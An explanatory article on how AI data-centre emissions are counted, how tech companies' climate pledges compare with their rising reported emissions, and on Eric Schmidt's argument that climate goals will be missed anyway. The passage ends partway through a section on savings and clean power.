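# Tech executives on climate change and AI data centres: the arguments that the environmental cost is worth paying

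## How data-centre emissions are counted and what it means to call them acceptable

A data centre is a building full of servers that run online services and train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have the largest fleets, and the industry calls them hyperscalers. Around 2020 all four set climate targets. A few years later demand for AI set off a building boom, and much of the electricity for the new data centres comes from gas or coal. Since 2023 the leaders of these companies, and of AI developers that rent or build data centres, have had to explain in public why they are building at a speed that raises emissions and makes the targets harder to meet.

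Some tech executives openly accept the environmental harm of AI data centres. Others say that AI will make up for it or that it is small, and some deny that there is a trade-off. Part of their dispute with critics is about how to count emissions. Under standard accounting rules, the annual emissions of the same large data centre can correctly be reported as either zero or several hundred thousand tonnes.

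### Where the emissions come from

Running a data centre causes emissions mainly through the electricity it uses. Servers run day and night, turn almost all their power into heat, and need more power for cooling. The amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) emitted depends on the local grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose figures nearly everyone in this debate uses, expects large regional differences at the end of the decade. According to its projections, summarised by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables will supply around 70% in the European Union.

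Data centres burn some fuel on site. They keep backup generators, mostly diesel, for power cuts. More recently, developers facing a long wait for a grid connection have begun to install gas turbines or engines beside the building, which is known as on-site or behind-the-meter gas power. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, the IEA estimated that 15 to 27 gigawatts of it may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site that relies on its own turbines needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in load.

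The rest comes from manufacturing the chips and the building's steel and cement, which all take a great deal of energy to produce. Most of these emissions occur before a data centre opens, but those from chips recur each time the owner replaces the servers.

### The scale

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives world consumption that year as 28,600 TWh, so data centres' share was about 1.7%, up from about 1.5% in 2024. World demand rose 3% in 2025, while demand from data centres rose 17% and demand from AI-focused ones rose 50%.

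In April the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, puts the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes that number to the Stated Policies Scenario, one of several futures that the agency models. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article on the Outlook for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains that the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if not yet in force, but excludes pledges without firm policy behind them. The figure therefore depends on policy, and it is uncertain for other reasons too. In April the IEA thought that bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, and that demand after 2030 could well exceed its central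 projection.

*AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, put the CO2 from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes, or 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes the world emits by burning fuel. The IEA expected that share to reach 1% by 2030 in its central case and 1.4% if AI grew faster. Kitson writes that the November 2026 Outlook projects a 70% rise in data-centre emissions by 2030, while their electricity use doubles. If both start from the same year, emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%, too little to offset the growth in demand. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), adds from the same Outlook that most of the increase comes from gas and coal plants. Technology companies are still the world's largest corporate buyers of green power, but their purchases are not keeping up with their electricity use.

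Data centres' share of emissions depends heavily on the total used for comparison. In April 2026 the IEA expected data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That is about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions that year, and about 1% of global emissions from all fuel burning in 2024. A faster-growth projection in IEA slides (2025) reaches 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all energy emissions. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* stresses that even dramatic growth starts from a low base. But the IEA also expected data centres to be one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions would still be rising in 2030, and Evans reports that the world total may already have peaked in 2025. Executives can therefore cite the IEA accurately when they call the footprint small, as can campaigners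 who call it one of the fastest-growing.

The IEA's figure of 180 million tonnes covers electricity for all data-centre work, of which AI is only a part, and excludes backup generators. *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, a news article reposted by e-mc2.gr, reports that the agency's projections also omit emissions from manufacturing chips, steel and cement. If so, the true footprint is larger than the headline figure, though the IEA also thinks AI could in principle save more emissions than data centres produce.

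### Scopes, certificates and matching

Most large companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard that sorts them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel the company burns itself, for instance in a diesel generator. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers, its construction and the use of its products, including those from making chips, steel and concrete.

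The boundaries between scopes follow ownership and contracts, so a business decision can move a tonne of CO2 from one scope to another without changing total emissions. If a company stops buying electricity from the grid and runs its own gas turbines, its Scope 2 emissions fall and its Scope 1 emissions rise. If an AI developer rents servers from a cloud company, the emissions from the electricity they use count as the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3. Adding the two companies' totals together would count those emissions twice.

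The Protocol has two methods for counting Scope 2 emissions, and companies are supposed to report both. Location-based counting multiplies the electricity a site used by the average emissions of the local grid. Market-based counting first subtracts the clean power the company has contracted for. The two results can be very far apart for a company that buys a lot of clean power, so a single "Scope 2" figure in a press release is close to useless unless the method is named.

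The proof of purchase is usually a renewable energy certificate, or REC. The owner of a wind or solar farm gets one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates, and whoever buys and cancels the certificate may claim that megawatt-hour. The owner can sell the certificate with the power or separately, as an "unbundled" certificate. An unbundled certificate may come from a ten-year-old farm on a distant grid, and the sale may add almost nothing to the farm's income.

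That is why researchers ask whether clean power is additional, meaning that the wind or solar farm would not exist without the buyer's money. A long contract signed before construction is much stronger evidence of this than an unbundled certificate, because the developer can borrow against the contract. Even then, additionality remains a judgement about what would have happened without the contract, which nobody can observe. A developer with several willing customers might have built the farm anyway.

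Timing also matters. Under annual matching, a company buys as much clean power over a year as it uses. Under hourly matching, it must match its use with clean power in every hour, on the same grid as the data centre. In an invented example, a data centre uses 100 MWh, 60 by day and 40 by night, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh at all hours. Its owner buys 100 MWh, certificates included, from a solar farm on that grid.

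| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Solar power bought (MWh) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Use covered in the same hours (MWh) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Location-based emissions (tonnes) | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Market-based emissions, annual matching (tonnes) | | | 0 |
| Emissions left under hourly matching (tonnes) | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose a data centre uses 60 MWh by day and 40 MWh by night, buys 100 MWh of solar power, and runs on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Its market-based emissions are zero because its purchases equal its use. The location-based figure ignores the purchase, so it is 100 × 0.4, or 40 tonnes. Hourly matching credits the solar power only when it is generated, and only up to what the data centre is using at the time. It therefore covers the 60 MWh used by day and none of the 40 MWh used by night, which gives a score of 60% and leaves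 16 tonnes. That score is a best case, since dark winter afternoons would lower it.

The spare 40 MWh of daytime solar go to other customers. If they displace gas power at noon, they cut emissions, which is the main argument for annual matching. The size of the cut depends on the grid, and where solar is already abundant at midday, another 40 MWh may displace very little.

If the data centre doubles in size and its owner doubles the solar purchase, the market-based figure stays at zero while the location-based figure rises from 40 tonnes to 80. A company can therefore report flat or falling emissions while growing very fast, without breaking any rule. Hourly matching doesn't show whether a purchase added clean power to the grid. If the solar farm was built long before the deal, the score is still 60%, even though the purchase may have added none.

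### What a statement concedes

In the strict sense, an executive treats the environmental harm as acceptable when she admits it and says that growth should go ahead regardless. A hypothetical example is "Yes, this will put more carbon in the air, and we should build it anyway." Her reason may be medicine, economic growth or competition with China, but she is still accepting the climate damage, because a benefit such as a new drug does not take CO2 out of the air.

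Most public statements concede less. An executive may say that AI will later offset the harm by cutting emissions elsewhere, or that the harm is too small to matter, which depends almost entirely on what total the emissions are compared with. He may promise to clean it up later, as chips become more efficient and clean power arrives. Or he may say that the harm is unavoidable for now because clean power takes longer to connect than the company can wait. Each of these arguments depends on a factual claim that could turn out false, and an executive who relies on one has not said what should happen if it does. An executive who denies that there is any trade-off has not accepted any environmental harm.

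One way to test how much a speaker relies on the claim that AI will repay its emissions is to ask whether they would want to stop building, or slow down, if it never did. If they would not, their position doesn't depend on repayment and is really strict acceptance. Interviewers rarely ask this, so the answer is usually a guess, and it is fairer to report the claim a speaker made than the one they seem committed to.

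Acceptance is open when a speaker states both the harm and the decision to go ahead, and implied when a listener has to infer one of them. A company that keeps a climate target on its website while signing contracts for gas turbines gives some evidence of acceptance, but its managers might instead believe that the emissions are trivial, or that they can buy enough clean power before the target date.

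It also matters which harm the speaker has acknowledged. A speaker who says "AI will need far more energy" has not conceded that emissions will rise, because they may expect the energy to be clean. Likewise, a remark about carbon doesn't cover the water a data centre uses or the exhaust its neighbours breathe. Headlines fairly often conflate these issues, which is a good reason to check the recording or transcript.

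The setting of a statement matters too. A personal remark on a podcast or at a conference shows how one person reasons and doesn't commit the company to anything, particularly if the speaker has already left his post. A company's position is what it publishes in its own name, such as in a blog post or sustainability report. Companies word these carefully, and an outside auditor often does a limited check of the emissions figures. A company can be held legally liable if a filed report, such as the annual report a listed company submits to the US securities regulator, materially misleads investors, so lawyers fill it with warnings. A line in such a report saying that the company may miss its climate goals discloses a risk and doesn't show that anyone at the company thinks missing them would be acceptable.

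Financial interests can influence any of these arguments. A former chief executive may still hold shares in his old company, and may have since invested in AI start-ups or the firms that sell them power. These interests do not make his argument wrong, but an audience told only his old job title would want to know about them.

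## What the companies promised and what they now emit

The four hyperscalers made voluntary climate pledges between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and set off the building boom. Amazon promised in 2019 to reach net zero by 2040, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Google and Meta promised the same by 2030. In January 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more than it emits, and to remove by 2050 all the CO2 it had emitted since its founding in 1975, directly or through its electricity use.

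Climate pledges can differ in how much they rely on removals, such as planting forests or storing CO2 underground. Microsoft plans to bring Scope 1 and 2 emissions close to zero, cut Scope 3 by more than half from its 2020 level, and remove the rest, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Google's goal includes halving emissions across all three scopes, according to ESG Dive. Meta has promised smaller cuts. The front page of its sustainability site, *Connecting to a better reality*, lists a 42% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2021 and Scope 3 emissions no higher than in 2021, both by the end of 2031. If Meta only held its Scope 3 emissions level, it would have to buy removals for almost all of its supply-chain emissions to reach net zero.

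Google and Microsoft also promised hourly matching by 2030. Google said in 2020 that it would run on carbon-free power in every hour and every region where it operates. Microsoft announced its version in 2021 and called it 100/100/0, meaning 100% of its electricity, 100% of the time, from zero-carbon sources on the grids it uses.

| Company | Pledge | Reported rise in emissions, 2025 | What the figure covers |
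|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 16% | The whole company, including online retail |
| Google | Net zero and hourly carbon-free power by 2030 | 18% | Google's own "ambition-based" total, which leaves out part of Scope 3 |
| Meta | Net zero in 2030 | 45% | 11.9 million tonnes, after subtracting contracted clean power |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative and hourly matching by 2030 | 25% | 20.3 million tonnes, after subtracting contracted clean power and applying some of Microsoft's own criteria |

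*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026), published on the sustainability news site Trellis, compares the four rises. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers its fiscal year, which ended in June, so it leaves out half a year of building that the others include. None of the totals separates out AI. Amazon's includes parcel deliveries, and Microsoft's includes Xbox consoles. Still, sustainability leaders at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all named AI data centres as the main reason for the increase.

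### The same company, several totals

The headline totals are market-based, and location-based totals are much higher. Meta's 11.9 million tonnes becomes 21.7 million.

Google publishes enough figures to support at least three totals. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, an outside check on the figures of Google's parent company, Alphabet, lists Scope 2 emissions of 2.8 million tonnes on the market-based method and 15.1 million on the location-based one. Adding 15.9 million tonnes of Scope 3 and a little Scope 1 gives either 18.8 million or 31.2 million tonnes. Google tracks its progress with a smaller "ambition-based" footprint. Its chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), explains in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that this footprint leaves out some Scope 3 emissions and credits certificates that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol does not yet recognise. Her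 ratios imply a total of roughly 14 or 15 million tonnes. The 18% rise, and the 81% rise since 2019 that ESG Dive reports, appear to use this footprint.

Microsoft also applies some criteria of its own to reach its total of 20.3 million tonnes. It counts certificates for cleaner aviation and shipping fuel, and it credits renewable power against the electricity its customers use to run its products. Under the Protocol alone, the total is 21.1 million tonnes. With location-based Scope 2, it would be about 30.4 million tonnes, up 15% in a year. Microsoft's emissions are lower under the market-based method but are growing faster, because of a decision about certificates.

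Clean-power contracts for data centres do very little about the emissions from making servers and buildings. Microsoft's emissions from capital goods, which include both, rose 44% in a year to 9.0 million tonnes. Meta's rose 58%. Google, citing business confidentiality, reports capital goods together with the use of its products, at 9.0 million tonnes, nearly half its Protocol total. These are also the least certain figures. Microsoft used supplier data for 78% of its capital-goods emissions, while Google used it for about 7% and estimated most of the rest from models and spending.

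Google, Microsoft and Meta are now far from their targets. Google would have to cut its current emissions by about 72% to reach half their 2019 level. By its own criteria, Microsoft's Scope 3 emissions rose from 12.3 million tonnes in 2020 to 17.4 million in 2025. To cut the 2020 figure by more than half, it would have to get below 6.2 million tonnes, a fall of about 65%, in the fiscal year ending in June 2030. Meta promised only to keep its Scope 3 emissions from exceeding their 2021 level, and they are now more than double that.

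### Microsoft's 34 million tonnes

When Microsoft published its report in July 2026, some news stories gave its emissions as 34 million tonnes and others as 20 million. Quartz tried to reconcile the two by describing 34 million as the gross figure and 20 million as what remained after carbon removal credits.

In a chart in Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), the solid line shows the company's reported emissions and ends at 20 million tonnes. The dotted line ends at 34 million and shows an estimate of what Microsoft would have emitted without buying carbon-free electricity, using sustainable fuels, making Xbox consoles more efficient, and cutting emissions in the supply chain for its Surface devices. In an endnote, Microsoft describes the dotted line as illustrative and excludes it from its emissions inventory. Removal credits do not account for the gap between the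 lines.

In his Windows Central report, *Microsoft's emissions just jumped 25% because AI datacenters are exploding in size*, Endicott corrected the error by going back to the endnote. He had set out to criticise Microsoft for its growing emissions, and he still called 20 million tonnes a massive amount.

Clean-power contracts probably account for most of the 14-million-tonne gap between the lines, since they lower Microsoft's Scope 2 figure by 9.3 million tonnes. Google similarly says its footprint would have been five times as large without its efficiency work and clean-power purchases. Both estimates assume that the company would have built just as much without buying any clean power.

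### How 24% more electricity became 945% more emissions

Microsoft's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose 24%, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals*. The company's fact sheet has the figures needed to explain why emissions rose so much faster.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
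| Electricity used (TWh) | 29.8 | 37.0 | +24% |
| Location-based Scope 2 emissions (million tonnes) | 9.96 | 12.03 | +21% |
| Market-based Scope 2 emissions (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 | +945% |

In the year to June 2024, Microsoft matched all its electricity use with renewable power or certificates. This cut its market-based emissions to 0.26 million tonnes, under 3% of the location-based figure. Long-term contracts and the renewable share of local grids covered 78% of its use, so unbundled certificates bought on short-term deals, mostly from existing wind and solar farms, must have covered at least the other 22%.

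In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying those certificates, and it left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. Its long-term contracts had grown, but unevenly. In North America they still cancelled nearly all emissions on paper, leaving about 1,200 tonnes out of 6.3 million. In Asia 2.0 million tonnes remained out of 3.1 million, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa 0.6 million out of 2.5 million. Asia and the Europe, Middle East and Africa region account for nearly all of the 2.7 million tonnes.

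The percentage is so high because the starting figure was so low. As a rough check, assume the certificates covered 22% of Microsoft's electricity in the earlier year, on grids of average cleanliness. Without them, its market-based emissions would have been about 2.4 million tonnes, and the rise to 2.7 million would have been small. The change also inflates the growth in Microsoft's total emissions, since purchased electricity accounts for 2.4 million of the 4.1 million tonnes added. If its Scope 2 figure had stayed flat, the total would have risen by about 10% instead of 25%.

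The decision itself put no extra carbon in the air, because the old wind farms kept running and their owners could sell the certificates to somebody else. But Microsoft also drew 24% more power, from grids that were only slightly cleaner than the year before. The location-based rise of 21% better reflects that change, though it gives Microsoft no credit for any new wind and solar farms that its contracts helped to build.

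The earlier market-based totals were therefore flattering. If buying certificates from an existing farm adds no clean power, Microsoft's near-zero Scope 2 figure for 2024 reflected its purchases and revealed little about the effect of its electricity use. Microsoft comes close to agreeing. In its fact sheet, it says it reconsidered how well the certificates served its long-term goal and now prefers contracts that bring new power to the grid. Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, told Axios that the change raises reported emissions in the near term but "creates greater long-term environmental value". Outside analysts broadly accept this. S&P Global, in *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), attributes the Scope 2 jump largely to accounting and procurement, and thinks the new approach could do more for the climate if Microsoft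 follows through on its investments. Following through matters because about half of the 40 gigawatts of clean power Microsoft has contracted for is not yet running.

Microsoft's documents differ on whether the change is permanent. In the foreword to its report, the company writes of "pausing" the certificates, in the energy chapter of "stopping" them, and in the fact sheet of having "discontinued" the programme.

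Microsoft also reports that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy. This can be true alongside the 2.7 million tonnes because the 100% is a worldwide annual total, and contracts supply only about 93% of it. For the rest, Microsoft counts renewable power already in the grids it uses. Scope 2 emissions are calculated market by market, so a surplus of solar contracts in Texas would not cancel emissions in Asia.

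### From moonshot to "getting harder"

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, called hourly carbon-free power a "moonshot" when he announced the goal in September 2020. Microsoft used the same word for its own carbon pledge. A moonshot is a project so ambitious that it may fail, so the word gave both companies an excuse in advance if they fell short. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, later used the metaphor to explain why its pledge had become harder to meet. He told Bloomberg in May 2024 that, judging by Microsoft's forecasts of AI's electricity needs, the moon was in effect five times as far away as in 2020.

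Smith admitted that the goal was further away, but he did not abandon it. Microsoft (2025) described itself as "resolute" in its commitment to its climate goals, and Meta (2025) wrote of leading in AI while continuing to make progress towards net zero in 2030. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that AI's energy needs would slow Google's progress, but that its 2030 target still stood.

Google's wording loosened in 2026. "Reaching our climate moonshots is getting harder," Brandt wrote on 30 June, adding that the goals had been "intentionally aspirational" from the beginning. That description fits how Pichai introduced the hourly goal, but it also prepares readers for a miss. She attributed the difficulty to slow grid connections, supply delays, regulation, and AI construction that is outpacing the clean-up of the grid. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* quotes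 Google's report that its long-term commitment "remains the same", but the quoted sentence is about reducing environmental impact in general and gives no date.

Marsh and Ford (2026), in *Microsoft May Abandon its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets*, reported for Bloomberg in May that Microsoft was considering whether to delay or drop 100/100/0, its hourly target. Their sources, who knew of the talks and asked not to be named, said the company had made no final decision. They also said that insiders had always regarded the target as a stretch, and that the cost of AI had tightened budgets in many divisions, including those working on the company's carbon footprint. A spokesperson said Microsoft was looking for ways to keep up annual matching but did not comment on the hourly goal.

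Microsoft does not appear to have announced a decision since. Its July report restates the 2030 carbon-negative goal. The report's progress summary mentions annual matching but not the hourly target, and its energy chapter mentions neither. These omissions are weak evidence of a retreat, but they are also what one would expect if Microsoft were undecided, or had decided and was in no hurry to announce it. Google, for comparison, reported covering about two-thirds of its hours with carbon-free power. Some critics think abandoning the target would be no loss, arguing that hourly matching is so costly and complicated that it discourages companies from buying clean power at all.

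The carbon-negative pledge also depends on carbon removal, which is in question too. Microsoft has been by far the largest buyer of removals. In August, *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante et réduit de 80 %* (Loupia, 2026) cited a Bloomberg finding that its purchases had fallen 80% from the same period a year earlier. Nakagawa had played down earlier reports of a pause. She told Trellis, for *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, that there had been "no change" in Microsoft's interest in long-term removal. Both accounts could be accurate, since Microsoft could buy less while remaining interested.

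A slowdown is serious because of how much Microsoft needs to remove. The 29 removal projects it added in 2025 should remove more than 45 million tonnes over about three decades, or about 1.5 million tonnes a year, and it has other contracts too. But it would need to remove up to 6 million tonnes in 2030 even if it hit its targets for cutting emissions, and more than 20 million if its emissions stayed at today's level.

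On 19 November 2026, Rachel Peterson, Meta's vice president of data centers, and Blair Swedeen, its global head of net zero and sustainability, wrote that the company was re-evaluating its "timelines, sequencing and interim milestones", including its 2030 net-zero date. They wrote that Meta had set its goals expecting steady growth and falling clean-energy costs, and that AI had outrun those expectations. They gave no date for a decision. According to Clancy, Meta is the first of the four companies to say publicly that it may move its deadlines. Its website still lists net zero in 2030 as one of two "big bets".

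### The case that there is no trade-off

Microsoft and Google deny that they have traded their climate goals for AI. Smith and Nakagawa (2026), in *Responsibly building the AI future*, the foreword to Microsoft's report, write that the company's greater willingness to revise its strategy "does not mean we are lowering our ambition". Brandt goes further for Google, saying its 2025 results prove that a company can separate growth from its carbon footprint. Google's operational emissions (Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2) fell 2% that year while its electricity use grew 37%.

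Both claims have some merit. Google signed agreements for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean power in 2025, and power that a company helps to build is worth more than a certificate from an old wind farm. Microsoft's best evidence is its decision to give up cheap certificates. A company that cared only about appearances would have kept buying them and reported a rise of about 10%. Microsoft stopped, knowing that its numbers would look worse and that it might lose its claim to be carbon neutral.

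But Google's proof covers only the emissions that clean-power contracts can reduce on paper. Its supply-chain emissions rose 25% in the same year, and its total emissions rose 18%. The 2% fall in its electricity emissions was calculated with the market-based method, which gives 2.8 million tonnes, compared with 15.1 million under the location-based method. According to Ernst & Young's document, no published figures outside Europe remove from the grid average the clean power that other buyers have already claimed, so two companies may count the same clean electricity.

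Microsoft may have kept its climate ambition while becoming less likely to achieve it. Nakagawa declined to confirm directly to Axios that the company was on track to be carbon negative by 2030, although Quartz quotes her as saying it remained focused on that goal. In June, Microsoft signed a deal with Chevron to run a new data-centre complex on gas power (Day, 2026, *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*).

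In the foreword, Smith and Nakagawa also concede more than its most quoted line suggests. They write that AI is driving up demand for energy, water, land and materials, and that sustainability solutions "are not scaling fast enough to meet demand". They call this tension real and "also productive", and say it is no reason to step back. They admit the harm and the decision to go ahead, but stop short of accepting the harm outright because they believe Microsoft will clean up later. Microsoft's own figures do not yet support that belief.

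### What a missed target costs

A company that misses a voluntary climate target pays no fine. US securities law also gives some protection to forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Microsoft's report contains many, including that some of its goals depend on the behaviour of customers and partners, and that it may not meet them "on time or at all" if its projects disappoint. Any penalty has to come from people who can withdraw something the company wants.

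Business customers are one such group, because part of Microsoft's footprint counts towards the Scope 3 emissions they report. *Open Letter To Microsoft* (2026), by ClimateAction.Tech, a climate group for technology workers, asks the company to restate its 2030 commitments as absolute reductions, adopt hourly matching region by region and build no new gas projects. Its signatories warn that environmental performance now affects what they buy. The organisers plan to send the letter in January 2027. In November it had 33 signatures, 18 of them from organisations and none from a household name.

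The threat is also weak because a customer who leaves Microsoft over its rising emissions would probably move to Amazon or Google, whose emissions are rising too. The letter also shows how hard these disclosures are to use. It states that Microsoft's operational emissions have fallen about 30% since 2020, which was true of the year to June 2024. By the following year they were five times the 2020 level, mostly because of the certificates.

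Investors could in principle do more. *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, on the website of PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, asks Meta to explain whether and how its AI expansion fits its climate commitments. The request does not require Meta to build less, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the company's votes. Share prices seem to respond to concerns other than climate. Quartz reported in July that Microsoft's shares had lost more than 24% of their value in 2026 as investors grew impatient with the cost of its AI expansion. Spending more on clean power or carbon removal would add to that cost.

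So far the clearest losses have fallen on carbon-removal firms, which often need a long contract from a large buyer before a bank will lend to them. Marsh and Ford write that Microsoft's cutback "sent tremors" through the market. Alexia Kelly, a former climate director at Netflix who now works on carbon markets at the High Tide Foundation, told them that AI is "an existential fight for survival for Big Tech", which puts all available money into building. If she is right, a penalty would have to be very large to change a company's plans.

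A company can also avoid missing a target by changing what it measures. Amazon has kept its 2040 pledge and added a 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its electricity (emissions per unit of power). Intensity can fall while total emissions rise, if electricity use grows faster than emissions. Similarly, Microsoft's emissions per million dollars of revenue fell 18% between 2020 and 2025, while its total emissions, counted the same way, rose 62%.

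## The argument that climate targets will be missed anyway

Microsoft and Google still say they intend to meet their climate goals, and Meta has not yet given up its 2030 deadline. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, no longer has a corporate target to defend and has been much blunter. In October 2024 he said the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI than hold it back.

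### What Schmidt said

Schmidt was speaking in Washington on 1 October 2024, at the first AI+Energy Summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security that he founded in 2021 and chairs. He also funds it, according to *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, a critical blog post from Disconnect. He invests in AI as well. His investments include White Stork, a defence company that tests AI-powered drones, according to a Mashable article reposted by CCStartup.

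ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* gives the context that most reports left out. Schmidt listed ways to save power, such as better battery materials and smaller losses in power lines, but said all of this would be "swamped by the enormous needs of this new technology". He called AI an "alien intelligence" that people might make mistakes with, and said "we're not going to get there through conservation". He thought efficiency would still improve because companies want smaller power bills.

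The interviewer asked whether it was possible to meet AI's energy needs and keep pace with climate goals. "My own opinion is that we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway," Schmidt replied, because "we're not organized to do it". He granted that AI's needs "will be a problem", but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI and still have the problem.

In the headline of Business Insider's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt says we should go all in* (2024), Schmidt says that "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". ITPro and Disconnect report the milder "not going to hit", which is probably what he said.

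Schmidt was more careful when he testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as SCSP's chair on 9 April 2025. The official transcript is *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He asked for "energy in all forms, renewable, nonrenewable, whatever", and soon. He thought data centres would need 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, probably from a mix of gas and renewables. He said he and others were investing in fusion, but it would arrive too late. He also said many people expect the industry's share of electricity generation to rise from 3% to 99%, which must be a slip or a wild exaggeration. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary who testified beside him, cited a forecast that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028.

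Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, asked Schmidt how AI could solve climate change. Schmidt said that climate change was real and a problem, and that AI would help Americans develop new materials and energy sources. "Our core argument is invest in the way we can now," he said, because the algorithms would make the future so much cleaner. He did not predict in this answer that climate goals would be missed. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), sets the aim of making energy "so abundant that it is nearly free" and mentions neither emissions nor climate targets. He has continued to treat power supply as the main worry, discussing a 92-gigawatt shortfall for US data centres in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March.

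### The argument in steps

Schmidt's 2024 remarks contain an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The world will miss its climate goals whether or not AI grows.
2. Saving energy cannot offset AI's growing demand.
3. Once the goals are lost, the extra emissions from AI cost little.
4. AI may solve the climate problem if it is free to grow.
5. Limiting AI would throw that chance away.
6. So it is better to build without limits.

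Schmidt never said outright that emissions do little harm once the climate goals are missed, or that any limit on AI would mean losing its help. His conclusion depends on something like both claims, and they are the weakest in the list. On a kinder reading, "anyway" means only that limiting AI would not be enough to meet the goals. That is mostly true, but it doesn't show that AI is worth its emissions.

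### Whether the forecast is right

Schmidt didn't specify which goals he meant, but they were most likely those of the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares those goals with what governments have promised. It published its latest Emissions Gap Report on 21 October 2026, and Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces much of the summary. UNEP concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree, so Schmidt was right about the 1.5°C goal.

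The 2°C goal is still possible, but governments are not on course to meet it. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, and full delivery of national pledges to 2.6°C. The outlook on current policies was worse when Schmidt spoke. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, gives the 2024 estimate as 3.1°C and shows that the projection with pledges was 2.3 to 2.5°C a year ago. Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026) attributes the rise in that projection to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions.

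| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| What new national pledges would deliver | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Emissions are not yet clearly falling. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2025, slightly less than in 2024. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, warned against declaring victory because the dip came from land-use emissions, which vary from year to year, while CO2 from fossil fuels kept rising.

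Restraining AI would do little to help meet the climate targets. Even if countries met their pledges in full, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the smallest-overshoot path and 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path. The IEA projects that all data centres will emit 350 million tonnes that year, about 2% of the larger gap and 6% of the smaller one.

Google and Microsoft are missing their own climate goals largely because of AI data centres, as their sustainability leaders have said. An executive cannot excuse AI's emissions by saying that a company will miss its target anyway if AI is the main reason for the miss.

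Forecasting failure because "we're not organized" is also somewhat circular. The world's failure to organise consists of decisions by governments and large companies, and Schmidt's audience included people who make them. The owner of a steelworks or an airline could reason as he did, and would be right that one industry's restraint would not close the gap. But if they all act on that reasoning, the forecast comes true. Climate researchers worry about this even when the forecaster is the UN. In September, UNEP published a separate report on the consequences of passing 1.5°C. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) presents researchers' criticism that the report said too little about phasing out fossil fuels.

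### Savings and clean power

Schmidt's claim that AI's demand will outweigh any savings looks right so far for electricity use, since the IEA projects that data centres' consumption will double by 2030 even with more efficient chips.

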